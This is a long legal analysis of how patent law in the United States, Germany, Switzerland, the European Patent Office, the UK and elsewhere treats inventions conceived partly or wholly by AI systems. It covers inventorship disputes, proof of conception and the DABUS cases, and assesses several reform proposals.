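Patent law has always depended on applicants to name the right people, but anyone they leave out can normally challenge the omission. Choi's claim to be a joint inventor defeated the trocar suit, and Shukh sued over patents that did not name him. Shchetynin and colleagues observe that this check fails for AI, which cannot assert rights or bring a claim. If an engineer takes credit for an AI system's design, there is no omitted colleague to object.

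Some deterrents remain. The engineer must sign a declaration that carries criminal penalties for a willful falsehood, and competitors have good reason to investigate if the company sues them. IPWatchdog advises inventors to write down plainly what the AI system did, because claiming unassisted conception when other records contradict it is worse than making no statement. The advice depends on such records existing, and a company that kept few prompts and no rejected designs would be harder to expose.

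An engineer can exaggerate their contribution without lying. After weeks of discussing a design with an AI system, the engineer may sincerely remember the crucial step as their own, particularly if the system presented it as a development of something the engineer had said. The engineer is also likely to be the only human witness.

The lenient reading of the 2025 guidance would relieve some of this pressure. In versions B and C, the engineer could admit that the AI system designed the channels, explain that they had studied and understood the result, and still be the inventor. In version D, the same admission would still lose the company its patent unless someone had read the file.

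AI companies and patent applicants have opposite incentives when they describe the human contribution. A developer that wants to show what its model can do benefits from stressing how little its staff contributed, and the First Proof rules did not allow humans to help the models at all. A patent applicant who used the same model in the same way would benefit from stressing their prompts, choices and feedback. Public accounts of the human role should therefore be read with some caution, because the same week's work could be described as a single prompt in an announcement and as sustained human ingenuity in a patent application.

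### Filing test cases

Shchetynin and colleagues propose testing how much human contribution patent offices require by submitting inventions that differ in how much the human did. A group of companies, universities or individuals would create the inventions, check that they were otherwise patentable and file applications in several countries. Each application would describe exactly what the human and the AI system had contributed. The group would appeal against rejections to obtain rulings from higher courts.

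In the strict version of the experiment, each invention has a human contribution φ between 0 and 1, and the AI contribution is 1 − φ. The group orders N inventions by human contribution, from φ = 0 to φ = 1. If patent offices behave consistently, they should reject every invention before some invention M for lack of a human inventor, and accept M and all later ones. The human contribution in invention M is then the minimum that the law requires.

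The proposal would replace speculation with decisions about real applications, but conception is not a quantity. An engineer might do 90 percent of the work on one plate while an AI system tests it and drafts the application, and 90 percent of the work on another while an AI system supplies the ratio. On the strict reading, the engineer invented the first plate but not the whole of the second, so no single value of φ could separate the applications that pass from those that fail. The proposal also includes a looser version of the experiment, to be combined with the strict one, that varies the field of technology and how people used AI. This version would give a less precise threshold but comes closer to the legal test.

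Henry Perritt tried something similar by himself on November 13, 2024, when he asked ChatGPT to design a generative AI system that searches for products and services that may infringe a patent. He drafted the entire specification with AI assistance and filed an application with the USPTO, along with a declaration about how he had used AI. He argued that he had contributed more than the engineers in the toy-transaxle example who had experimented with the AI system's design and changed it. His infringement detector is one of the few recent technical designs with a public account of the human role, though he wrote that account himself.

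The USPTO issued a final rejection on March 17, 2025. According to Shchetynin and colleagues, the examiner found the invention obvious and its subject matter ineligible for a patent, but did not object to inventorship. They suggest that the examiner may have considered Perritt's contribution sufficient, or may have known that the guidance was under review after the January 2025 executive order. It is also possible that the examiner already had two good grounds for rejection and saw no need for another. Perritt had disclosed the AI system's contribution and invited a decision on his own contribution, but did not receive one. Any appeal would have concerned obviousness and eligibility, the only grounds of rejection.

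## What happens to a patent when no human conceived the claim, or nobody can prove it?

Examiners seldom question inventorship, so a company may well get a patent on an AI-generated design. The risk comes later, if the company sues a competitor. The competitor's lawyers can then demand documents, question the engineers under oath and look for anything that would invalidate the patent.

Fortress Iron, a railing company, lost two patents this way in *Fortress Iron v. Digger Specialties*, which the Federal Circuit decided on April 2, 2026. Everyone who contributed to the railing was human, but lawyers soon began asking what the decision means for inventions that came partly or wholly from AI.

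### How Fortress lost its patents

Fortress had named its owner, Matthew Sherstad, and an employee, Kevin Burt, as the inventors of its ready-made railing panels. It had left out Hua-Ping Huang and Alfonso Lin, who worked for the Chinese quality-control company and had suggested how to stop the cables from rotating.

Fortress sued a rival, Digger, in January 2021. Digger then learned what Huang and Lin had done, and Fortress acknowledged that both were joint inventors. Fortress found Lin and added him as an inventor, but Huang had left his employer in 2016 without giving anyone his contact details.

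Section 256 of the patent statute provides two ways to correct the list of inventors on a granted patent. The director of the USPTO may issue a certificate of correction if all the parties and assignees apply for it and prove the facts. A court may also order the correction after "notice and hearing of all parties concerned". Under section 256, a mistake about inventors does not invalidate a patent if the owner can correct it by one of these routes. Fortress had used the USPTO route for Lin. It conceded that it could not do so for Huang, and asked the court to add him instead.

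The appeal therefore depended on whether Huang was a "party concerned", which no court had decided on facts like these. Fortress argued that he was not, since being named an inventor could only benefit him. Judge Lourie, who had dissented in part in the AZT case, replied that nobody knew whether it would. The statute also does not limit concerned parties to people who stand to lose money, and the court had held in 2001 that an inventor with no ownership rights in a patent is still a concerned party, so the patent could not be corrected without notice to Huang.

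Fortress also argued that one true inventor on a patent is enough. It pointed out that section 101 allows "whoever invents" something to patent it, and that Congress had repealed section 102(f), which denied patents to anyone who "did not himself invent" the subject matter. Lourie answered that the Act defines the inventor of a joint invention as the individuals "collectively", so "whoever" cannot mean only some of them. Section 102(f) had barred people who were not inventors from getting patents, and courts were striking down patents for omitting inventors before it existed.

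He also reasoned that if a correctable error does not invalidate a patent, an uncorrectable one must. This is a sensible reading of the statute, even though it does not follow logically. Congress would have had little reason to save patents from an error that would not have invalidated them. The court held that a patent is invalid if it "incorrectly lists its inventor(s) and cannot be corrected according to law".

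This is a harsh result for a company that had admitted its mistake and was trying to credit Huang. As IPWatchdog observes, up-to-date contact information would have saved both patents.

### Replacing the missing man with an AI system

If Sherstad and Burt had instead described the rotating cables to an AI system and adopted its solution, they could not have added the AI system to the patent as an inventor, even if it was easy to find.

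Crowell & Moring's *Who Invented That?* (2026), a law firm's note on the railing case, considers a hypothetical lawsuit in which documents reveal that an AI system conceived the whole of an invention that the patent attributes to humans. Fortress might have saved its patents by finding Huang, but the firm concludes that in the hypothetical case there would appear to be no lawful inventor to substitute and no way to save the patent.

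Under *Thaler v. Vidal* an inventor must be a human being, so an AI system left off a patent is not an omitted inventor, any more than a simulation program would be. Volpe Koenig's *If AI Can Be Rightfully Named as a Joint Inventor* argues that if AI systems could be joint inventors, the railing decision would threaten any patent that failed to name one. Because they cannot be, the only question is whether the named humans conceived the claim.

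The reply seems right about the statute, but it does not save the patent that Crowell & Moring describe. Section 256 covers two errors, omitting an inventor and naming someone who is not one. If the company names its engineer as the inventor of the version D cooling plate, it makes the second error. Removing the engineer would leave the patent with no inventor, so the company cannot correct the patent, and the rule from the railing case applies even though no inventor was omitted.

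The reply matters more when humans conceived part of the claim. Sherstad and Burt would still have contributed the panel and its early design, so the patent would correctly name them and would omit no other human. A challenger could not rely on section 256. It would have to argue for the strict reading of conception, under which humans must have conceived every limitation, and a court that preferred the lenient reading would uphold the patent.

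The two arguments also differ in how much the owner could lose. Fortress lost its patents entirely over a missing inventor. A lack of human conception would presumably invalidate only the claims it affects, because courts judge conception claim by claim and the Patent Act presumes each claim valid independently of the others. For example, the engineer might have conceived the channels and the ratio in claim 1, while an AI system suggested an unusual coating for claim 2. If the AI system counted as a missing inventor, the company would lose both claims. Otherwise, the company would lose at most claim 2, and claim 1 would still cover plates with the coating.

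An omitted human inventor may also co-own the patent and license that share to the defendant in an infringement suit, as Choi did in the trocar case. An AI system's contribution creates no rival owner who could do this.

No court is known to have ruled on any of this. Crowell & Moring treated it as an open question in April 2026, and IPWatchdog's analysis of the railing case, which drew reader comments in September, cites no decision that resolves it.

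### Who has to prove what

In the railing case, everyone agreed on who had invented what. But if the engineer in version C insists that they worked out the ratio, a competitor has to prove otherwise. The USPTO presumes that the named inventors are correct, and courts likewise presume that a granted patent is valid. A challenger must overcome that presumption with clear and convincing evidence, which means showing that something is more than probably true, but not proving it beyond reasonable doubt.

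Missing evidence therefore tends to help the patent owner. IPWatchdog points out that if the record doesn't contain enough evidence to show who conceived an invention, it also doesn't contain enough to prove that the named inventor did not. A patent on a design that no human conceived is invalid in principle, but it may remain in force for its full term if nobody can show how the design came about.

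The protection has limits. Crowell & Moring advise companies accused of infringement to ask for evidence of how the inventors used AI, which could turn up a chat history the engineer had forgotten. Once a challenger proves that the list of inventors is wrong, the owner must show that section 256 can fix it. The presumption also helps little in a sale or license negotiation, because a prospective buyer can doubt the patent and offer less for it.

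Inventors cannot prove conception by their word alone. Judge Stark, quoting earlier decisions, explained in *Global Health Solutions LLC v. Selner* (2025) that inventors may be tempted to describe events in their own favor, and that even honest witnesses can convince themselves that they thought of something valuable. An engineer could make the same honest mistake after a long conversation with an AI system. Courts apply a "rule of reason", weighing all the relevant evidence to decide whether the inventor's story is credible. They give the most weight to documents and objects from the time of the work.

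According to the law firm Finnegan, people who say a patent wrongly left them out as inventors must similarly prove their contribution by clear and convincing evidence, with support beyond their own testimony. Showing that they discussed the invention with the named inventor may not be enough.

### Two emails and a Word file

*Selner* was a dispute over a wound ointment that suspends droplets of an antiseptic in petroleum jelly. Ordinary versions need an emulsifier, which can irritate the skin. Marc Selner, a podiatrist, and Bradley Burnam, a businessman who had worked with him on the product, each claimed to have realized that heating the two ingredients separately, to different temperatures, made the emulsifier unnecessary. The Patent Trial and Appeal Board found that Selner had emailed the idea to Burnam by 12:55 p.m. on February 14, 2014, and that Burnam had emailed it to Selner by 4:04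 p.m. that day.

Burnam's company objected that Selner's emails were only his own word in another form. The Federal Circuit disagreed, in part because AOL's mail server had automatically recorded when each message was sent and to whom. This metadata was independent of anything Selner had written.

In October 2026, the court extended this reasoning to files on an inventor's own computer. *Google v. Valtrus* concerned a patent on merging results from several search engines. Google argued that the invention was obvious in light of a patent filing made about five weeks before the application for Valtrus's patent. Under the older law that governed the patent, Valtrus could defeat this argument by showing that its inventor had the idea before that filing and that work toward the application then continued with reasonable diligence. Its evidence was a declaration from the inventor, his original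 descriptions of the invention and the metadata in the Microsoft Word files.

Google objected that the inventor controlled both the documents and the metadata, according to *The whey forward*, IP Update's digest of recent rulings. The judges held that the metadata could still corroborate his testimony because he had not written it himself, and Google had acknowledged that corroboration need not come from a human. Esfandiari (2026), in *CAFC Agrees Google Failed to Show Unpatentability of Claims*, reports that all 23 challenged claims survived and that the decision is precedential, so it binds later panels of the court.

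Earlier inventors were less successful with similar evidence. In *Apator* (2018), the inventor produced emails that mentioned attachments, along with drawings he said were those attachments, but only his own declaration connected the two. Finnegan reports that the Federal Circuit found this inadequate because corroboration "must not depend solely on the inventor himself". Winston & Strawn's *No earlier conception date shown because no corroborating evidence of dates* describes a dispute between Fidelity and Groove Digital in which the Patent Trial and Appeal Board gave no weight to metadata on documents that nobody else was shown to have seen at the time. The board would find it harder to justify that approach after *Valtrus*.

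Owners still have to produce the files. JD Supra's *Metadata of conception documents could help independently corroborate inventor testimony* discusses Kolcraft, a company whose inventor testified that his dates came from file metadata. Kolcraft never submitted the files, and it lost.

*Valtrus* is less helpful for proving conception than it may seem. The court assumed that the Word metadata was authentic without deciding the point, and a record on the inventor's computer is presumably easier to alter than one on AOL's server. More importantly for AI, the metadata helped to establish when the inventor had the idea but could not show where he got it. If the cooling-plate engineer types a ratio of 0.85 into a Word file, the metadata will record the same author and time whether the engineer worked out the number or copied it from a chatbot.

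### What a chat log can show

A chat log contains both sides of the exchange, so it can help show where an idea came from as well as when. A court could compare the messages much as the board compared the emails in *Selner*. The log supports the engineer if the engineer mentioned branching channels before the AI system first drew them, but it may be the competitor's best exhibit if the AI system drew them first. The board also inferred that Burnam had copied Selner's earlier email, because his closely resembled its wording. An engineer whose account of the invention repeats an AI system's phrasing could face the same inference.

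Many prompt logs will show only that the engineer worked hard. Two hundred prompts asking for more even cooling or a cheaper plate are good evidence of effort, but each one gives a goal, not a way to reach it. Even a minute-by-minute prompt history does not prove conception if the solution always appears first in the AI system's replies. In IPWatchdog's view, keeping more records can add proof of activity without adding proof of conception.

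An inventor may still be able to prove conception when someone else drew the design. In *NFC Technology v. Matal*, a contractor had produced the circuit-board layout for a prototype. The law firm Wiley's *Federal Circuit Patent Bulletin* explains that the documents still supported the inventor, Charrat. The contractor's paperwork described Charrat's company as the client that had provided the "concept", and he alone gave final approval to build the board. An engineer who gave an AI system a written description of the channels before it drew them would have comparable evidence. The engineer in version C also commissioned the work and approved the result, but could not show a concept that came before the drawing.

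A record of why that engineer rejected the first two plates may be more useful evidence than the whole prompt history. Suppose the engineer wrote at the time that the first plate would clog at its narrowest branches, the second needed a stronger pump, and the third avoided both problems because of the ratio by which its channels narrowed. The note would explain why a limitation of claim 1 works. Unlike a prompt asking for even cooling, it would also show that the engineer understood the design before the company filed.

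That might be enough for the company on the lenient reading, but not on the strict one. An AI system can also write convincing reasons for rejecting a design, so the note would be stronger evidence alongside the engineer's own calculations or a colleague's memory of the discussion.

IPWatchdog also recommends that inventors write a short "conception statement" during the project, giving a date and a name and describing the solution rather than the goal. The statement is still the inventor's own account. After *Valtrus*, the file's metadata may corroborate the statement's date, but the company would need other evidence that the idea came from the inventor.

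### Deception and copying

If a company knowingly names a false inventor, courts can refuse to enforce the patent as well as invalidate it. This defense, known as inequitable conduct, applies when the owner obtained the patent by deceiving the USPTO. Since *Therasense v. Becton, Dickinson* (2011), the challenger generally has to prove that someone specifically intended to deceive the USPTO, and that the USPTO would not have allowed the claim if it had known the truth.

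Falsely naming the engineer in version D would probably meet the first requirement. Intent is harder to prove. An engineer who studied the plate and believed this was enough under the 2025 guidance may be wrong about the law without being dishonest, and IPWatchdog notes that poor records are not evidence of intent. An internal email telling staff not to mention the AI system in the application, however, would be.

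An accusation of inequitable conduct can still be expensive to fight, because it is easy to make and hard to resolve before trial. Challengers cannot count on an early win either. In February 2026, the Federal Circuit set aside a summary judgment (a ruling without a trial) of inequitable conduct involving three patents in *Global Tubing v. Tenaris*, according to WilmerHale's *Federal Circuit Patent Watch* (2026).

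Conception can also matter when someone copies a company's invention and files first. The original inventor can then bring a derivation proceeding at the USPTO. The petitioner must show that its inventor conceived the invention and communicated it to the first filer before that party filed. The first filer can still win by proving that it had the idea independently. *Selner* was the first such proceeding under the 2011 patent reform to reach the Federal Circuit. *Love Letters Gone Wrong* (Crouch, 2025) calls derivation proceedings narrow and rare exceptions to the rule that the first to file gets the patent.

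If a supplier saw the file for the version D plate and applied for a patent on it, the company would struggle to win a derivation proceeding, because it has no human inventor from whom the supplier could have derived the design. The supplier's patent should still be invalid, since the supplier did not conceive the plate either, but the company would have to prove that another way. Even if the company's engineer had conceived the plate, the company would have to reconstruct the history of the design by a deadline that runs from publication, with no presumption in its favor.

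### What remains of an unpatentable design

A company that loses its patent in court is often worse off than if it had never applied. The USPTO normally publishes applications 18 months after filing, so by then competitors have had a full description of the plate for years. Once the court invalidates the claims, competitors may make the plate themselves, unless that would infringe another patent. State legislatures can do little to prevent this. In *Bonito Boats v. Thunder Craft Boats* (1989), the Supreme Court struck down a Florida law that barred boatbuilders from copying a rival's hull by using it as a mold, because the law gave patent-like protection to designs that federal law left open to everyone.

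If the company realizes before publication that no human conceived the plate, it can withdraw the application, or not file one, and keep the design secret. Trade secret law protects information that is valuable because others do not know it, as long as the holder takes reasonable steps to keep it confidential. The law does not require human conception, so an AI agent's design can qualify as easily as an engineer's. But trade secret law forbids only improper ways of getting the information, such as theft or breach of confidence, so a competitor may buy one of the cars, cut open the battery pack and measure the channels.

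Secrecy would work better for a new way of applying the coating, if nobody could work out the method from the finished plate. The human-conception rule is therefore likely to harm a company less when its AI systems improve its manufacturing processes than when they design products that customers can take apart.

Keeping a process secret is also risky, because a competitor's engineer might later conceive the same process and patent it. The company would have a defense if it had been using the process commercially in the United States for at least a year before the competitor filed.

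Publishing the design removes most of that risk. A published description counts against later patent applications regardless of who or what created the design, because the test is what was available to the public before the filing date. The company could then keep making the plate without worrying that someone else would patent it, though its competitors could make it too. If an engineer later conceived a real improvement, the company could seek a patent on that improvement, but anyone could still use the original plate.

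## What other rules could decide who the inventor is?

A US company that names the engineer in version C as the inventor of the cooling plate risks a court finding that the engineer never conceived it. In Germany, where courts look for a person who influenced the result, the company could name the engineer and state on the official form that the engineer had prompted an AI system to generate the plate. Reformers have proposed several other rules that would not require human conception.

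Thaler's applications make the existing rules fairly easy to compare because he sought patents on the same inventions in 18 jurisdictions. The count comes from *Patent*, a web page of The Artificial Inventor Project, the group behind the applications, led by the law professor Ryan Abbott. Nearly every office and court agreed with *Thaler v. Vidal* that a machine cannot be an inventor, but they disagree about whether Thaler himself can be.

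### Human influence in Germany

The German patent office refused Thaler's application for the drinks container in 2020. When he appealed, he asked the court to do one of four things, in order of preference:

1. accept DABUS as the inventor, "c/o Stephen L. Thaler";
2. rule that the application needed no inventor;
3. accept Thaler as the inventor, and let him add to the description that an AI system called DABUS had created the invention;
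4. accept Thaler as the inventor, described on the form as the person who had prompted DABUS to generate the invention.

According to JUVE Patent's *You can file patent applications on AI-assisted inventions*, the German ruling went further because most courts elsewhere only had to decide whether Stephen Thaler could name DABUS as the inventor.

In *DABUS* (2024), the German Federal Court of Justice accepted only the wording that said Thaler had prompted DABUS. It agreed with courts abroad that an inventor must be a natural person. Under German law, inventing something gives the inventor rights, and a machine cannot hold rights.

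The judges used an existing German test for joint inventors to decide whether someone who used AI could be the inventor. Under that test, a contribution need not be inventive in itself, and courts do not check which features of the claim were already known. They exclude only people whose contributions did not influence the overall success, were insignificant to the solution, or followed someone else's instructions. The court concluded that a human contribution is enough if it "significantly influenced the overall success", even when an AI system made the main contribution.

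This resembles the USPTO's withdrawn 2024 guidance, which also required a significant human contribution. But the USPTO said that owning an AI system or merely giving it a problem was not enough. The German court listed several possible contributions, including making, owning or training the system, starting the search, and choosing among its results, but did not decide which would be enough. The engineer in version B would probably pass, because the constraints shaped the plate even though the engineer never thought of branching channels.

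The court saw no need to be more precise because, according to the scientific knowledge of the time, no system searched for technical solutions without any human preparation or influence. There would therefore always be someone to name as the inventor. Malte Köllner, a patent attorney for Thaler in Germany, told JUVE Patent that there is always a human influence and that "what kind is of no importance". His claim is slightly stronger than the ruling, in which the court treated the kind of influence as unimportant for the case at hand.

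The court's reasoning is weakest where it moves from some human influence to a significant one. People built the agent in version D, and somebody at the company switched it on. If building a general-purpose agent counts as a significant influence, its developers are inventors of whatever their customers' copies design. If it does not, the channels in version D may have no inventor in Germany either. The engineer's coating might count as a significant influence for claim 2 if it matters to how well the plate works.

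In practice, the company would seldom have to resolve this. The German patent office does not check whether the named inventor is the right one, and the court noted that a mistake has no direct effect on the application. The remedies it mentioned are for people who think they are the true inventor, and an AI system cannot use them, as is also the case in the United States.

Thaler's third and fourth requests both named him as the inventor and described the same events. The third failed because a statement that DABUS had "created" the invention cast doubt on whether Thaler was claiming to be the inventor. In the fourth, he was described as having "prompted" DABUS, which made it a means he had used.

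Daria Kim (2025), in *The Illusory Standard of Significant Human Contribution to AI-Assisted Inventions*, criticizes the court for accepting this wording while ignoring what it suggested about the invention's origin. On her reading, "any human would do", so the inventor may become a legal fiction, and trivial involvement may be enough to qualify as one. She thinks the court put patenting AI-assisted inventions ahead of the idea that an inventor earns the title.

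Kim is right about the procedure. The court still formally requires a significant contribution, and a later court could enforce that requirement, but only if somebody brought a case. How much the fiction matters depends on the purpose of naming an inventor. A fictional inventor does little harm if the name only helps to establish who owns the patent, but more if the name is a form of credit, as it is in German law. The lower court had relied on "inventor's honour" to explain why a machine could not be named.

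Thaler's victory entitled him to have his application examined. He does not yet have a full German patent on the container.

### Switzerland and the European Patent Office

The Swiss test is more specific. *Artificial Intelligence is not an inventor* (2025), the Swiss Federal Administrative Court's press release on its ruling of June 26, 2025, says an inventor can be someone who contributes substantially to the AI system's data processing, recognizes the outcome as a patentable invention and applies for a patent. Owning the system is not enough by itself, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Swiss Federal Administrative Court ruled on inventor designation for AI-generated patent invention*. The court ordered the Swiss office to continue examining the application with Thaler as the inventor, and the office did not appeal.

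The Swiss court credited Thaler with helping to train DABUS and recognizing that its output was an invention. This is hard to reconcile with his earlier statements to the USPTO that DABUS had only general training and that the machine had recognized what was new. The Swiss rule would probably exclude version D, because nobody studied the plate before the company filed. It would include version C if the engineer's prompt and choice amount to a substantial contribution.

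The European Patent Office (EPO), which examines applications for most of Europe, refused to accept DABUS as an inventor, and Thaler appealed. In December 2021, the office's Legal Board of Appeal decided the flashing beacon case. The EPO's *J 0009/20 (Designation of inventor/DABUS II)* (2021) records its holding that a machine is not an inventor under the European Patent Convention. The board reached the same result in the container case, where Thaler had offered to name nobody and to claim the patent as the owner and creator of DABUS, as Just Patent Law's *J 8/20* (2022) recounts. The board refused, but remarked that it knew of no case law preventing the user or owner of such a machine from naming himself as the inventor.

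Thaler took this up in a divisional application, which splits off from an earlier application and keeps its filing date. He named himself on the form but attached an addendum stating that DABUS had conceived the invention and that he was not an inventor "under traditional criteria". An EPO technical board dismissed his appeal on February 5, 2026, in *Designation of inventor/DABUS* (2026).

The EPO does not verify who invented something, but it requires a clear and consistent designation. The board could not tell whether Thaler was naming himself, DABUS or both. An addendum with milder wording, that he "had caused" DABUS to conceive the invention, failed for the same reason. The addendum also stated that DABUS had identified what was new and important, which the board regarded as "the core work of an inventor".

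Thaler then submitted, in German, the sentence that the German court had accepted. The board rejected that too, partly because the EPO's form is meant for applicants who are not the sole inventor, whereas on the German form Thaler had also stated that the inventor was the applicant. His last request contained only his name. The board declined to consider it because he filed it less than a month before the hearing, after twice refusing an invitation to submit a new request at the earlier stage.

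Thaler therefore lost because of his explanations and his timing, not because the board held that the container lacked a human inventor. The board said that developing an invention with AI still takes "some human input or influence", so one can in principle identify a person who made a causal contribution. It also reasoned that the convention does not exclude AI-generated inventions from patents, but that the requirement to name a person would exclude them if the AI's users could never be inventors. The Federal Circuit had faced a similar conflict in *Thaler v. Vidal* and accepted that the inventor requirement could leave an otherwise patentable invention without a patent.

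The board did not decide what kind of contribution is enough. Taken literally, "causal" is a very low standard, since whoever switched on the agent in version D helped cause the plate. The question may come up again, because Just Patent Law (2026) notes that Thaler has already filed another divisional application.

He told the board that he attached the addendum because misrepresenting oneself as an inventor is a crime in many countries, including the United States. A company that files in both Europe and the United States has a similar problem, because stating frankly that AI conceived the plate can defeat its European application, while silence may look like deception to a US court. Law360's *How Agentic AI Is Testing The Limits Of Patent Law* (2025) predicts that applicants will find it increasingly hard to coordinate their accounts of inventorship.

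### The United Kingdom and other countries

British law is closer to the American rule. In *Thaler v Comptroller-General of Patents, Designs and Trade Marks* (2023), the UK Supreme Court held unanimously that an inventor must be a natural person. It cited an earlier case in which Lord Hoffmann described the inventor as the person who came up with the inventive concept. The court said it was interpreting the Patents Act 1977, not deciding whether inventions by autonomous machines should be patentable.

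Lord Kitchin, who wrote the judgment, added that the outcome "might well have been different" if Thaler had said that he was the inventor and had used DABUS as a highly sophisticated tool (Mondaq, *Thaler's AI patent application confirmed as deemed withdrawn in the UK*). Thaler then named himself as the inventor in a divisional application, but the High Court refused to let him change his position (IPKat, *No take-backs for Thaler on AI inventorship claim*, 2025).

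*Artificial Intelligence (AI) and Inventorship (Update of SCP/37/5)* (2026), a survey by the World Intellectual Property Organization, the UN agency for patents and copyright, reports that Thaler argued his understanding of the law had changed but his view of the facts had not. The difficulty was that the UK office had years of statements in which he denied being the inventor. According to the survey, the court said that the office does not normally investigate who invented something but may act when a statement is obviously defective. Kitchin's remark is therefore most useful to applicants who call themselves the inventor from the beginning.

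The table shows the legal position in four other countries, according to WIPO's August 2026 survey and, for the Korean appeal, the Artificial Inventor Project's page from March.

| Country | Decision on DABUS | Latest known status |
|---|---|---|
| Japan | Two courts limited inventors to natural persons | Final since March 2026, when the Supreme Court dismissed Thaler's appeal |
| Canada | The patent commissioner refused the application in June 2025 | Thaler had appealed to the Federal Court by December 2025 |
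| South Korea | The Seoul High Court upheld the office's decision against Thaler in May 2024 | Under appeal in March 2026 |
| South Africa | The patent office issued a patent in July 2021 with DABUS as the inventor | Issued patent |

South Africa's patent is weak support for AI inventorship because the office does not examine whether an invention is new or obvious. The Artificial Inventor Project replies that the office does check formalities, including inventorship. Still, no South African court has explained why a machine can be an inventor.

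Japan may reconsider its position through policy. AIPPI's *AI as an Inventor of Patents?* reports that the government's 2025 intellectual property program did not rule out crediting AI. The program considers whether a system can set an agenda, select solutions and evaluate how well they work, all of which the agent in version D does.

A few places depend less on naming a human inventor. Israel does not require applicants to name an inventor, although a Tel Aviv court ruled in December 2025 that Thaler could not name DABUS. The Artificial Inventor Project says that Cyprus and Monaco have reported allowing companies to be inventors.

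### Naming the AI system and giving its owner the patent

Abbott and Thaler want patent law to recognize the AI system as the inventor and give the patent to the system's owner. They rely on accession, the property rule that gives the owner of a tree its fruit and the owner of a cow its calves. Their project applies the same reasoning to paintings from a 3D printer and bitcoin from a mining computer.

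The best argument for this rule is that it lets applicants tell the truth. The company in version D could say that its agent designed the plate, no engineer would have to take undeserved credit, and the patent would still have an owner who could license and enforce it. Inventors and owners are already different parties in most patents.

The main objection is that a machine has no rights to pass on, and its owner does not acquire them by accession. The UK Supreme Court held that Thaler was wrong to treat an invention as tangible property, to which the owner of a machine might acquire title. Mondaq's *Canadian Patent Appeal Board says AI cannot be an inventor* reports that the board similarly found that AI can neither hold nor assign rights.

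A legislature could avoid this problem by writing a new ownership rule. An Australian judge adopted one in July 2021, when he accepted DABUS as an inventor and found that its owner had the clearest claim to the patent. A larger panel of the same court reversed his decision the next year. *Artificial Intelligence Systems as Inventors?* (Kim, Drexl and colleagues, 2021) had criticized the decision for relying on unverified assumptions about what DABUS could do and for overlooking the consequences of treating something without legal capacity as an inventor.

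In version D, this rule works well if the company built its own agent. If the company rents the agent from an AI developer, accession would give the patent to the developer, who could end up owning designs made for thousands of customers. The analogy doesn't help much here, because someone who rents a 3D printer normally expects to keep what it prints. Giving the patent to the user would be more sensible, but then owning the machine would no longer determine who gets it. Contracts could settle many of these cases, as employment contracts do now.

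### Treating human and AI contributions as equivalent

Mukherjee and Chang argue that human and AI contributions can become impossible to separate, and they call their solution "functional equivalence". When reasonable records do not show who contributed what, the law would treat the contributions as equivalent when allocating rights. All the rights would go to people, and Mukherjee and Chang do not claim that people and machines have equal moral status.

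For patents, they would name the humans who:

- orchestrated the AI-assisted discovery;
- verified and validated the result;
- reduced the invention to practice.

The named inventor would have to explain how the invention works and how to reproduce it, instead of just pointing to a successful output. The applicant would also have to tell the patent office about the AI system's material involvement. Mukherjee and Chang acknowledge that the United States would need new legislation to adopt this test.

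Their strongest argument is against having one rule for separable contributions and another for inseparable ones. Courts would first have to decide which rule applied, and that could be as hard as deciding who had the idea. Two companies might also get different results for the same work because one had a clearer log. A test based on who ran and checked the project avoids much of this, since a company can usually establish those facts.

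The proposal's patent rule is broader than its general principle, however. The principle covers only cases in which the origin of the idea is unclear, but the rule applies even when the AI system plainly supplied the pivotal insight. Mukherjee and Chang say the rule would resolve the DABUS problem, although nobody disputed DABUS's role for the purposes of the US case. Uncertainty about who contributed what cannot justify applying the rule to inventions whose origin is clear. That would need a separate argument that people who direct and test AI research deserve patents, or that society benefits from giving them patents.

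"Orchestrated" is also vague. The engineer in version C asked for evenly cool cells and picked a design, which may or may not be enough to count as directing the project. The verification requirement is more useful because it gives the company a reason to have someone check the plate, whereas the lenient reading of the USPTO's 2025 guidance may reward an engineer who only reads the file.

Version D would probably fail this test, because the agent chose the problem and ran the tests, and no human verified the result. If an engineer had tested the plate and worked out why the channels did not clog, the company would have a much better case. It might still have to show that launching an agent with no particular problem in mind counts as orchestrating the discovery.

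### Naming the person who arranged or recognized the result

British copyright law has a simpler rule for computer-generated works. Mukherjee and Chang cite a 1988 statute that treats the person who arranged for the work to be created as its author. A patent version would name whoever set up the process that produced the invention as the inventor. Law360 lists giving rights to an AI system's operator or trainer as an option.

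The advantage of this rule is that somebody will nearly always have made the arrangements, even when nobody had the idea. In version D, that could be the employee who gave the agent its tools, budget and permission to look for problems. But the developer trained the agent, a manager approved the spending and another employee may have connected it to the test equipment. The law would have to specify whose arrangements matter most. It might well be the company's, in which case the rule would determine ownership and credit no individual with inventing.

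Another rule could name the first person to recognize that the result is an invention as the inventor. Recognition is already one part of the Swiss test. It can take skill, especially if the AI system returns thousands of candidates and only one is useful. Requiring recognition also ensures that at least one person understands the invention well enough to tell others about it.

However, on its own, this rule would reward the first person to open the file. An intern might recognize the invention in the plate an hour before the head of engineering, though neither contributed anything to it. If nobody at the company studied the plate, a supplier's engineer who saw the file might be the first to recognize it. The law would also have to require that the person had lawful access or a role in the project, much as the Swiss court also requires a contribution to the AI process. Version D has no inventor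 under the recognition rule because no human had recognized the invention when the company filed.

Patent systems have in the past rewarded people for something other than conception. WIPO notes that between the 14th and 16th centuries, European monarchs granted privileges for bringing in inventions from abroad as well as for making new ones. A ruler who wanted a new industry could reward the person who introduced it, even if someone else had thought of it. Modern laws have mostly abandoned this practice. According to the High Court of New Zealand, for example, Parliament changed patent law in 2013 partly to stop mere importers from counting as inventors.

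### A shorter right or no patent

A legislature could also leave the definition of an inventor alone and create a *sui generis* right, meaning one of its own kind, for AI-generated inventions. Mukherjee and Chang mention the European Union's database right as a possible model. That right lasts 15 years and protects investment in compiling data, even if the selection is not creative.

The best argument for a shorter right is that protection should be proportionate to the investment. If an AI agent can design a plate in an afternoon, the company may need only a few years without copying to recover its costs, rather than the 20 years a patent can last. Mukherjee and Chang object that such rights could flood markets with cheap, protected output. They also worry that a right in the output would not settle who must warn customers or recall a product. The second objection is less persuasive, since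 ordinary patents do not settle that either.

A bigger problem is getting companies to use the shorter right. Suppose it lasted five years. The company in version D would have to admit that no human conceived the plate to get that protection, but it might get 20 years by naming an engineer and not disclosing this. Patent offices usually cannot tell from an application whether a person conceived the plate. Unless they could check how inventions came about, the shorter right would attract mainly honest applicants and those whose records showed that no human conceived the invention.

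Germany already offers a lesser form of protection called a utility model, which lasts up to ten years. Thaler obtained one in 2022. But utility models are also available for human inventions, so applicants who choose one are not admitting anything about AI's role.

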